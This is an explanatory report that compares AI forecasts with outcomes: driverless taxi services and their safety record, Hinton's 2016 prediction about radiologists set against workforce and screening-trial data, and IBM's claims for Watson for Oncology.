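China has had driverless services for nearly as long as San Francisco. In August 2022 Baidu received permits to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, more than three years after its target date for offering rides to the public. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, and a peak of more than 250,000 in one week that October. Two smaller Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run paid services. None of the three carries paying passengers in the United States.

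All these services are Level 4, and nobody sells a Level 5 car. The closest thing to a driverless car that private buyers can get is Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, which Tesla offered to invited customers from 13 November 2026. It costs $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 a month for the software. It drives only inside Tesla's taxi zones in Texas and Florida, and owners can't hire it out. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month, and that the software owners need to free a stuck car was still a week or two from completion. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was also asking how Tesla had concluded that the car was legal. Tesla's other customers have "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)",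 which still needs a person to watch it.

### Remote staff and empty miles

When a Waymo car cannot work out its surroundings, it sends a question to a person in a remote centre. That person can look through the cameras and advise, but the car still does the driving. In California in the third quarter of 2026, cars stopped for such help 161,824 times, according to Hubbard. That is about four times per hundred rides, or once every 206 miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that this is "highly automated" driving with many humans behind the scenes, and should not be called autonomous.

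Remote support for driverless cars works as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes the car requests confirmation from a human. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests came in at once that they piled up. Cars sat waiting in the road, adding to the jams, and the company suspended the service until the next day. California's new rules for driverless cars set standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News, and let emergency officials order the cars out of an area.

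Waymo's costs also depend on miles without passengers. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in that quarter, 18 percent more than in the previous one, while the number of rides fell. The cars had no passengers for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. Hubbard suggests several reasons, including a fleet that has grown faster than demand and cars driving around areas that Waymo is preparing to open, but the data don't show which of them apply. Requests for remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, so Waymo pays people to help empty cars as well as those with passengers.

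Regulators have also delayed Waymo, though only by months. On 14 August, California's Public Utilities Commission approved a request Waymo had filed on 28 January to serve a much larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento (CPUC, 2026).

### Two suspensions on the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. Engineers had been working towards freeway service since Google started the project in 2009. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

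In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars had driven into roadworks. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo found that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company halted freeway rides, sent new software to 3,871 cars in June, and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

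On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driving without a human at the wheel on California's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five markets that had them, including Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its taxis kept running on ordinary streets. On 20 November the company said it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

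Nobody was hurt in these incidents, but the regulator was concerned that the cars kept driving into places where people were working, even after the June fix. Remote staff are also less useful when a car is moving fast, as the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins explained in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). At 70 miles per hour a car covers about 100 feet a second, so it travels about 300 feet if a human takes three seconds to answer a question.

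### The crash record

The best peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers every mile that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January 2025, and compares their crashes with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

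The authors' employer has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check much of the work, because companies must report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA and Waymo publishes its data. The human crash rate is harder to establish, because many minor crashes never reach the police and their number must be estimated. Serious crashes are much less likely to go unreported, so the 85 percent figure depends less on such estimates, but it is also based on far fewer crashes.

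Waymo has since published figures covering more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026, which show 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer serious ones. No journal has reviewed these figures. Reimer raised a further problem with Sataua, that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

A regulator might ban cars from freeways despite this record because it comes mostly from city streets and because all the cars run the same software. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars made this mistake on the same day.

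### Why a good demonstration says little

A passenger on a short test ride can hardly tell a good driverless car from one that needs help ten times as often. Waymo's cars of 2026 stop for remote help once every 206 miles, so a five-mile ride in one would go without needing help about 98 times out of 100. If someone had taken that ride in 2016, they would have concluded that the problem was solved. But a car that needed help every 20 miles or so would still have completed the ride without it more than three times out of four.

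Developers first get a driving system to handle what happens on every trip, such as lane markings, traffic lights and cars ahead. They must then deal with a long list of situations that are each rare. Nearly all of Waymo's recalls and stoppages in 2025 and 2026 involved such situations. The table uses the reports already named and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooding.

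| Situation | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School bus stopped with red lights flashing | Stopped, then drove on too early | Recall in December 2025; most of the violations NHTSA is now examining came after the fix |
| Traffic lights dead across a city | Waited for remote staff to confirm | Service suspended overnight, December 2025 |
| Flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed but did not always stop | Recall in May 2026 |
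| Freeway lane closed for roadworks | Drove in, sometimes between the cones | Recall in July 2026, second recall in November |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | Followed the signals, then had a collision after something blocked the view of the officer | Recall in November 2026 |

Human drivers handle most of these cases without thinking, because they understand what a school bus or a police officer is for. The software has to learn or be told what matters each time, and a rule that usually works can fail in a rare situation. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, for example, but Cruise's car did so with a woman underneath it.

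Rare situations are also slow to find. If one comes up on average once in a million miles, a fleet must drive about three million miles to have a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once. Google's fleet had driven about one million miles by the middle of 2015. Engineers can simulate a known situation thousands of times, which speeds up the repair, but they have to think of it or encounter it first. As they repair faults, the remaining ones take more miles to find.

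Proving that a car is safe takes even longer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how long. The death rate for American drivers at the time, r, was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 0.0000000109 per mile. If a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn).

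A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers has to drive far enough that a fleet with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. So e^(−rn) must equal 0.05. That makes rn equal to 2.996, or roughly 3, and therefore:

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Google's fleet, at its 2015 rate of 10,000 miles a week, would have taken more than five hundred years.

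This is the easiest version of the test, since it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, again with 95 percent confidence, takes about 8.8 billion miles, because the tester needs to observe nearly a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone and would need other methods.

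Waymo's 270 million miles are close to the 275 million that the test requires if there are no deaths, but there has been one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human rate of 1.09 also includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was blameless. The test therefore requires at least 435 million miles. The human rate also covers every kind of road in the country, including fast rural ones that Waymo's taxis seldom use.

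Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. At the human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury as the distance needed to show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. Waymo has driven enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced its first million miles without a monitor on 3 September 2026. Even with no injuries, that distance would have been too short to rule out that the car was more dangerous than a human driver.

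The executives who set dates between 2015 and 2017 had seen impressive test rides, but their cars had driven very few miles. In November 2017, GM announced that it would run robotaxi fleets in 2019, which left it at most 25 months. To reach 275 million miles in that time, its test cars would have had to drive 11 million miles a month from the first day. Waymo's entire California fleet drove about that much in the summer of 2026.

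## Radiologists: predicted replacement and a growing profession

The best-known forecast about radiologists came from a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, at a conference in 2016, whereas forecasts about driverless cars came mostly from companies with a commercial interest in them. People still argue about what Hinton claimed. He made a prediction about software and gave advice about training doctors, but most listeners also took him to mean that radiologists would lose their jobs.

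### What Hinton said in 2016

Hinton was speaking in Toronto at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. *Is the Singularity Near?*, an essay by a retired radiologist on a website about MRI scanning, gives the fullest version of his words. The table breaks his statement into parts.

| Hinton's words | What kind of statement it is |
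|---|---|
| A radiologist is "like the coyote that's already over the edge of the cliff" | A picture of a doomed profession, with no date |
| "People should stop training radiologists now." | Advice |
| "Within 5 years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", which he called "completely obvious" | A capability forecast, due in 2021 |
| "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." | A second deadline, 2026, and a claim about supply |

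His reason was that a program would "get a lot more experience" than any doctor. He didn't say which scans he meant, or whether the software had to beat an average radiologist or the best one.

Hinton did not say in the passage that hospitals would employ fewer radiologists by a certain date. Journalists added that claim. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece, says he predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. Knowable Magazine says he predicted that computers would replace radiologists in that time. The inference was natural, because nobody would stop training radiologists unless they expected to need fewer of them.

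Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, remembers Hinton as extraordinarily confident. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, were on stage with Hinton and did not object. Gans considers the prediction to have been within Hinton's expertise, but says the recommendation depended on many things outside it.

After medical school, an American radiologist spends a year in general medicine, four years in radiology and usually another year or two on a speciality, as a trainee explained in The New Republic in 2024. Someone who started in 2017 would have qualified in 2022 at the earliest. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* (Christensen, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) puts the average career at about 35 years. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists therefore depended on how many hospitals would need until the late 2050s, but his forecast ran only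 to 2026.

### Others who expected the same

In September 2016 Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, both doctors, published *Predicting the Future* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", because both groups mostly interpret digital images, which are easy to feed to a program. They also expected machines to become more accurate than people soon, but gave no year. Because they wrote about work rather than jobs, their prediction would have been correct if software had taken over half the reading at a hospital and the same doctors had moved to other tasks.

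The next year a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field, released CheXNet, a deep network that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team trained it on 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients and then compared it with four radiologists on 420 more. They scored each reader by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines two quantities:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

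Precision is the share of the reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are correct, and recall is the share of actual pneumonia cases that the reader finds. On the F1 score, which combines the two, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the average radiologist 0.387. Ng announced the result on Twitter and asked whether radiologists should worry about their jobs.

Both scores are low. The team had no laboratory confirmation of who had pneumonia, so it judged the readers against the radiologists' own labels, and the radiologists often disagreed with each other. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history, which a hospital doctor would normally have. CheXNet's result covered one disease, under conditions that removed some of the humans' advantages, so it did not answer Ng's question about whether radiologists would be displaced.

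Medical students took notice of such claims. The trainee in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of them.

### Radiologists, training places and pay

The number of American radiologists has grown since 2016, although the size of the increase depends on who is counted. A Yale team found 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Researchers at the American College of Radiology found a rise of 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a lower count, 31,960 in May 2023, partly because its survey leaves out doctors who own their practices.

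This growth is modest, at a little under 1 percent a year in the Yale figures and about 1.8 percent in the College's. The number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. Some hospitals added radiologists much faster. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota now has about 400, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

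Training places, a more direct test of Hinton's advice, rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, from 1,090 to 1,449. The table's totals combine the diagnostic and interventional places that AuntMinnie (2026) lists for the national match, which assigns new doctors to training programmes. Interventional radiologists treat patients as well as reading scans, for example by guiding a tube through an artery.

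| Year | Places offered | Places filled | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,324 | 1,323 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,354 | 1,352 | 2 |
| 2024 | 1,376 | 1,369 | 7 |
| 2025 | 1,449 | 1,423 | 26 |
| 2026 | 1,513 | 1,473 | 40 |

Hinton's forecast may have deterred some students, but radiology training programmes still filled all but one of their places in 2022. The number of places limited the supply of new radiologists, and *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* attributes part of this limit to a 1997 law that capped the training posts funded by federal insurance at their 1996 level. Few places have gone unfilled since 2024, but the number is rising, and Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that fewer people applied this year. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in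 Texas, says she worries that talk of replacement is putting students off. Nobody has measured how much of the decline in applicants is due to this.

If the country had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, it would today be without those who started training from 2017 to 2021 and qualified between 2022 and 2026. At 1,090 to 1,324 a year, that is 5,450 to 6,620 radiologists, or about one in six of the 37,482 whom Christensen and colleagues counted in 2023.

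Hospitals still have radiologist jobs they can't fill. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites 7,469 active job adverts in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The figures come from RadBoard, a recruiting platform that collects adverts from other job boards, so they may count some vacancies twice. RadBoard also found that 82.4 percent of adverts did not mention AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*.

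Radiologists' pay has also risen, although published figures differ widely. In an essay that Gans quotes, Deena Mousa puts the average income in 2025 at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000 for the same year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found a mean of $353,960 in 2023, again excluding practice owners, who tend to earn more. Consumer prices rose by more than a third between 2015 and 2025, so even a 48 percent rise means that real pay grew by perhaps a tenth, despite the shortage of radiologists.

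Radiologists' workload has grown faster than their numbers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, or roughly 3 percent a year. In Britain the number of radiologists grows by 3 percent a year and demand for diagnostic work by more than 5 percent, according to *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages*. Partly for this reason, the share of American radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. Most of that increase came before the pandemic, and the American College of Radiology suggests burnout as a possible cause.

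### The 26 percent that has not happened yet

Most articles about Hinton's forecast now include the figure of 26 percent, which is the projected growth in the supply of radiologists over about three decades. Dans (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, misreports it as the rise in demand over the ten years since Hinton spoke.

The number comes from Christensen and colleagues, who work with the American College of Radiology's policy institute. They took the radiologists enrolled to treat patients of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, estimated how many leave at each career stage, and added the new radiologists that training programmes would produce. If the number of training places stays at its 2024 level, the total rises from 37,482 radiologists in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, an increase of 25.7 percent. If places keep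 growing, it reaches 52,591, an increase of 40.3 percent. If doctors keep leaving at the higher rate seen since the pandemic, the total is about 3,100 lower than at the earlier rate.

The workforce is forecast to grow 25.7 percent over 32 years, or only 0.7 percent a year. That is less than half its growth rate of about 1.8 percent a year between 2014 and 2023, though journalists quote the 25.7 percent figure as evidence of a boom.

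It is also a trend forecast, in which Christensen and colleagues extended recent patterns of training and retirement without trying to predict what software would do to the job. The same institute's companion study projects that Americans' use of scans will rise by 17 to 27 percent by 2055, depending on the type of scan, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*. That projection is also based on population growth and ageing. Both studies assume that what Hinton predicted won't happen, so neither is evidence against him. Some radiologists doubted the numbers too. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* quotes one who was "highly skeptical" of any 30-year projection of the workforce.

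*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) sets Hinton's forecast beside a shortage of about 600 imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area. The shortage is of technologists, who operate the scanners, so it doesn't directly test his forecast about radiologists, the doctors who read the images.

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active American radiologists grew by about 10 percent in ten years. Anyone who predicted in 2016 that hospitals would employ at least as many radiologists in 2021 or 2026 was right.

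### What the software can read

Hinton's claim about capability held up much better than the claim about job losses, and the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In January 2020, a team from Google and several hospitals reported in *Nature* that its program had beaten all six radiologists in a test on 500 mammograms, the X-rays used for this screening. The result came within Hinton's five years, but it was a laboratory comparison on one kind of image.

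Trials in ordinary clinics took longer. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low- and medium-risk images, and two read the riskiest. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

| MASAI result | With AI | Two radiologists |
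|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The software cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent, and they found more cancers. A program can raise the number of cancers found by picking up tiny growths that would never have caused harm, but if the extra cancers were all of that kind, just as many dangerous cancers would appear before the next screening. The last row, which the team published in January 2026, shows that the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was slightly lower with AI. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to check that the AI group did no worse, and the results met that standard.

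PRAIM, a German study published in 2025, was larger but not randomized. It included 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where 119 radiologists chose whether to use the software on each scan. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without, and called women back for more tests at about the same rate. The software also showed a warning when a radiologist passed a scan it had rated highly suspicious, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because radiologists chose when to use the software, they may have used it on different kinds of cases. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which is weaker than random assignment.

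In both studies a doctor still looked at the scans. MASAI shows that software plus one radiologist can do the work of two, but it is not direct evidence about software working alone. The saving also depends on two radiologists normally reading each scan, and American clinics normally use only one.

In theory, software and doctors together should do better than either alone. In Knowable Magazine, Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, describes a hypothetical program that finds 95 percent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 percent. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would both miss only 0.5 percent (5 percent of 10 percent). Real mistakes overlap, because faint nodules are hard for both to find, but the radiologist would still catch some of what the program missed.

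Experiments have mostly failed to find that gain. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a program's predictions. The program alone was more accurate than nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. Yet on average they diagnosed no better with its predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen themselves. Information about the patient's history did improve their diagnoses.

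Doctors can also trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from AI. Very experienced readers were correct about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent. Nina Kottler, who runs AI for a radiology company, told Knowable Magazine that she would watch how often each doctor agrees with the software. A radiologist who accepts 99 out of 100 answers from a program that is right 95 times misses at least four errors and is not checking carefully enough.

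Checking a program's results is harder when the disease is rare. If 6 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, a program that detects 90 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy women will flag about 5 women with cancer and 50 without. A doctor then has to reject about nine in ten alarms without getting into the habit of rejecting them all.

Outside screening, the record is more mixed. Radiologists in Spain quoted in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* say that on emergency X-rays of the chest and bones, software is about as good as an ordinary radiologist or emergency doctor, but worse than a radiologist who specialises in that part of the body. It sometimes mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour. Most programs on sale look for only one finding in one type of image. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them, and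 ask each the right question, to cover even a modest part of a day's work.

General AI models, which accept any picture and any question, could remove that limitation. In September 2025 Suvrankar Datta and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam*, a test of 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees 45 percent, and GPT-5, the best general model tested, 30 percent. Two months later the same group reported 51 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first general model to beat the trainees. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the gap with qualified radiologists is probably smaller now. Specialised developers are also building more general systems. In September 2026 the journal *Science* published a general medical-imaging system from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026).

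Whether Hinton's capability forecast came true therefore depends on the criterion, as it did for driverless cars. It came true within the five years he gave if software had to beat radiologists on one well-studied type of image, and within ten if it had to be good enough to take over part of the reading in a real screening programme. But the plain meaning of "do better than radiologists" covers any scan a hospital sends them, and by that standard specialists were still well ahead in the best published evidence up to the end of 2025.

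### Why better software did not remove the jobs

Software that reads some scans well has not led hospitals to hire fewer radiologists. Three explanations are common: cheaper reading increases demand for scans, radiologists do more than read scans, and the law requires a doctor to be involved. Some of these explanations are much stronger than others.

Hinton now favours the first. In a June 2026 interview he said that health care is "elastic", meaning that people buy much more of it when it becomes cheaper or easier to get. A radiologist's time is a large part of the cost of a scan. If AI makes radiologists faster, scans get cheaper, doctors order more of them, and radiologists stay busy. The transcript is in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026).

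Lower prices do increase demand for scans, but that effect alone is too small to make up for the reading time AI saves. Suppose reading is 30 percent of the cost of a scan and AI halves the reading time. The scan becomes 15 percent cheaper, but the number of scans would have to double for radiologists to spend as many hours reading as before. People respond to medical prices far less strongly than that. The best-known experiment on the subject, which RAND ran in the 1970s and 1980s, found that a 10 percent price cut raises medical spending by about 2 percent.

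Queues for scans make Hinton's argument more plausible. The trainee in The New Republic pointed out that some hospitals have months-long backlogs, and patients there will use any extra capacity whatever the price. Demand was also rising for reasons unconnected with AI. The population is ageing, more Americans have health insurance than before 2010, and doctors order unnecessary scans. In England, demand for CT and MRI scans has grown by 10 percent a year since 2013, which was before Hinton spoke and before hospitals had deep learning tools.

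There is also little evidence that AI has made radiologists faster. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that it has yet to do so, according to Queer Podcasts' *The Job AI Was Supposed to Kill*. Jeff Chang, whose company sells software that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it saves close to an hour a shift. That is about 12 percent of an eight-hour shift, and a hospital would need only 14 percent more scans to fill the time. Caseloads rose by 25 percent in about seven years, so growth in work would absorb a saving of that size without any job losses.

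The second explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, according to Mousa's essay. They spend the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and to patients, teaching, and checking that colleagues have ordered the right scan. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital could manage the same number of scans with a third fewer radiologists, which is a large cut but much less than replacement. If caseloads kept growing at the recent rate, demand for radiologists would return to its earlier level in about thirteen years.

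Hinton's forecast also relied on a mistaken idea of the job, since most radiologists do more than interpret scans. He told Big Technology that his "model" was a former student, a doctor who did not particularly like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

A third barrier is law and money. Medicare and Medicaid, the two big American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Private insurers are also wary, because a faulty program could harm many more patients at once than a careless doctor. In the United States, a company that retrains its model also needs new approval, which slows improvement.

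Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist, told Xataka that European law forbids replacing radiologists with AI because it classes such software as high-risk and requires effective human supervision. The European Union postponed these requirements this summer to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review, so they can't explain what hospitals did over the last ten years.

The American payment rule is a better explanation, because a clinic that let software read scans alone would not get paid. But the rule would be decisive only if clinics were otherwise ready to do without the radiologist, and for most scans they were not. Companies did get products approved. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, 1,041 were for radiology, according to a CNN report in GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). Hinton's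 figure was "of the order of a hundred", about a tenth of the actual number for radiology. Yet the trainee who wrote in The New Republic in 2024 had only one basic AI package on their workstation.

### Early or wrong

Hinton has revised his forecast several times. *Is the Singularity Near?* reports that he changed his view substantially within months, after learning how much of a radiologist's job does not involve reading scans. But a 2017 magazine interview, which a reader copied into a forum on AuntMinnie, quotes him using the coyote image again. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he gave software another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038.

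In May 2025, Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* by email that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) reprints the passage). At that point he expected doctors and AI to read scans together. A year later he told Big Technology that AI would end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps consulted on "a few very tricky cases". He conceded that he had been "way early".

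His defenders have a reasonable case when it comes to reading scans. Software was far from useful in 2012, beat radiologists on a narrow test in 2020, and by 2025 was taking over close to half of the reading in a large Swedish trial. Even if its date is wrong, a forecast that gets the direction right is of some use to a medical student whose career will last until 2060.

The wrong date made Hinton's forecast much less useful to the people who had to decide in 2017 how many radiologists to train. In 2016 he told people to stop training radiologists, but in 2026, when an interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer of them, he said, "I don't know for sure". He expects them to go on discussing treatment with patients and doing their other work. He has therefore given up the forecast's most famous claim, that radiologists would no longer be needed, though his prediction that AI would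 take over reading scans is merely late.

The new version has no deadline either. The author in The New Republic complains that predictions of doom can always be updated, however often they fail. Nobody can yet judge Hinton's claim that AI will read nearly all scans, so it would be unfair to count it for or against him.

People used to call radiologists the canary in the coal mine. Gans points out that it is a good sign for other workers that radiologists are still in work, because theirs was the job that AI seemed most likely to take. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because radiologists have so far faced mostly programs that look for one thing at a time, and an insurance rule guarantees them a role in every American scan that Medicare pays for. Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs should be reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI does not make a sudden leap to general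 intelligence.

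## IBM Watson in cancer care: the claims, the audit and the sale

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, in about 2014, and four years later it counted 230 hospitals as users. Unlike the driverless car services, which did not exist by their promised dates, Watson for Oncology was a product that hospitals paid for, but it could not do what IBM's executives said it would.

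### What IBM promised between 2013 and 2017

In February 2013, IBM, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the health insurer WellPoint jointly announced Watson's first commercial use. They said in Memorial Sloan Kettering's release, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, that the new products would "help transform the quality and speed of care".

That October the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it was using Watson for its own "mission to eradicate cancer". MD Anderson (2013) described more modest plans for a program that would summarise a patient's records, suggest treatments and look for suitable clinical trials, starting with leukaemia.

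Ginni Rometty, IBM's chief executive, made much larger claims. In April 2015, just after IBM had set up its Watson Health business unit, she told the television interviewer Charlie Rose that "our moonshot will be the impact we will have on healthcare" and that it had already started (Slabodkin, 2015, *IBM CEO*). In Healthcare IT News' *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty on inspiration, AI, Watson, advice to young women*, she described the moonshot as having "Watson help beat cancer".

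In February 2017 she told more than 7,000 people at a health technology conference that AI in health care "is real, it is here, and it is mainstream", and that it could bring a golden age if people shaped it wisely. She said she would never have been arrogant enough to think IBM could change more than a small piece of health care, but that the moment had come to change "large pieces" of it, as Healthcare Innovation's *Cognitive Computing Has Put Us on the Verge of a "Golden Age"* (2017) reported.

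Nobody can check a forecast of a golden age. The claim closest to a checkable forecast used the figure of 80 percent, and IBM's leaders gave at least four versions of it in 2017. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported one from Davos in January. Rometty gave another on CNBC on 20 June, which appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, and a third in an interview in BusinessWorld's *IBM sees AI changing, not eliminating, future jobs*. The fourth is in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a September investigation by the medical news site STAT.

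| Occasion in 2017 | What Watson would do | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Davos, January | Work out what causes 80 percent of cancers by the end of the year | A scientific breakthrough |
| CNBC, June | "Address, diagnose and treat 80 percent of what causes 80 percent of the cancer" | Unclear, but at least a tool for diagnosis and treatment |
| Interview | Be trained on what causes 80 percent of the world's cancers by the end of the year | Unclear |
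| IBM executives to STAT, September | Offer guidance on 12 cancers that make up 80 percent of the world's cases by the end of the year | A software update |

The September version described a planned product, and IBM came close to delivering it, since the program covered 13 cancers by July 2018. The Davos version did not come true. The most likely explanation is that all four versions go back to the product plan, and that an executive describing it to a general audience turned "advice on the cancers that make up 80 percent of cases" into "the causes of 80 percent of cancers". An investor or hospital manager who heard only the Davos version would have expected something very different from what IBM was building.

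Rometty also said on CNBC that Watson would "impact" 20,000 cancer patients by the end of 2017. IBM later claimed 84,000 patients by mid-2018, so she may well have been right if "impact" includes every patient whose doctor used Watson on their case.

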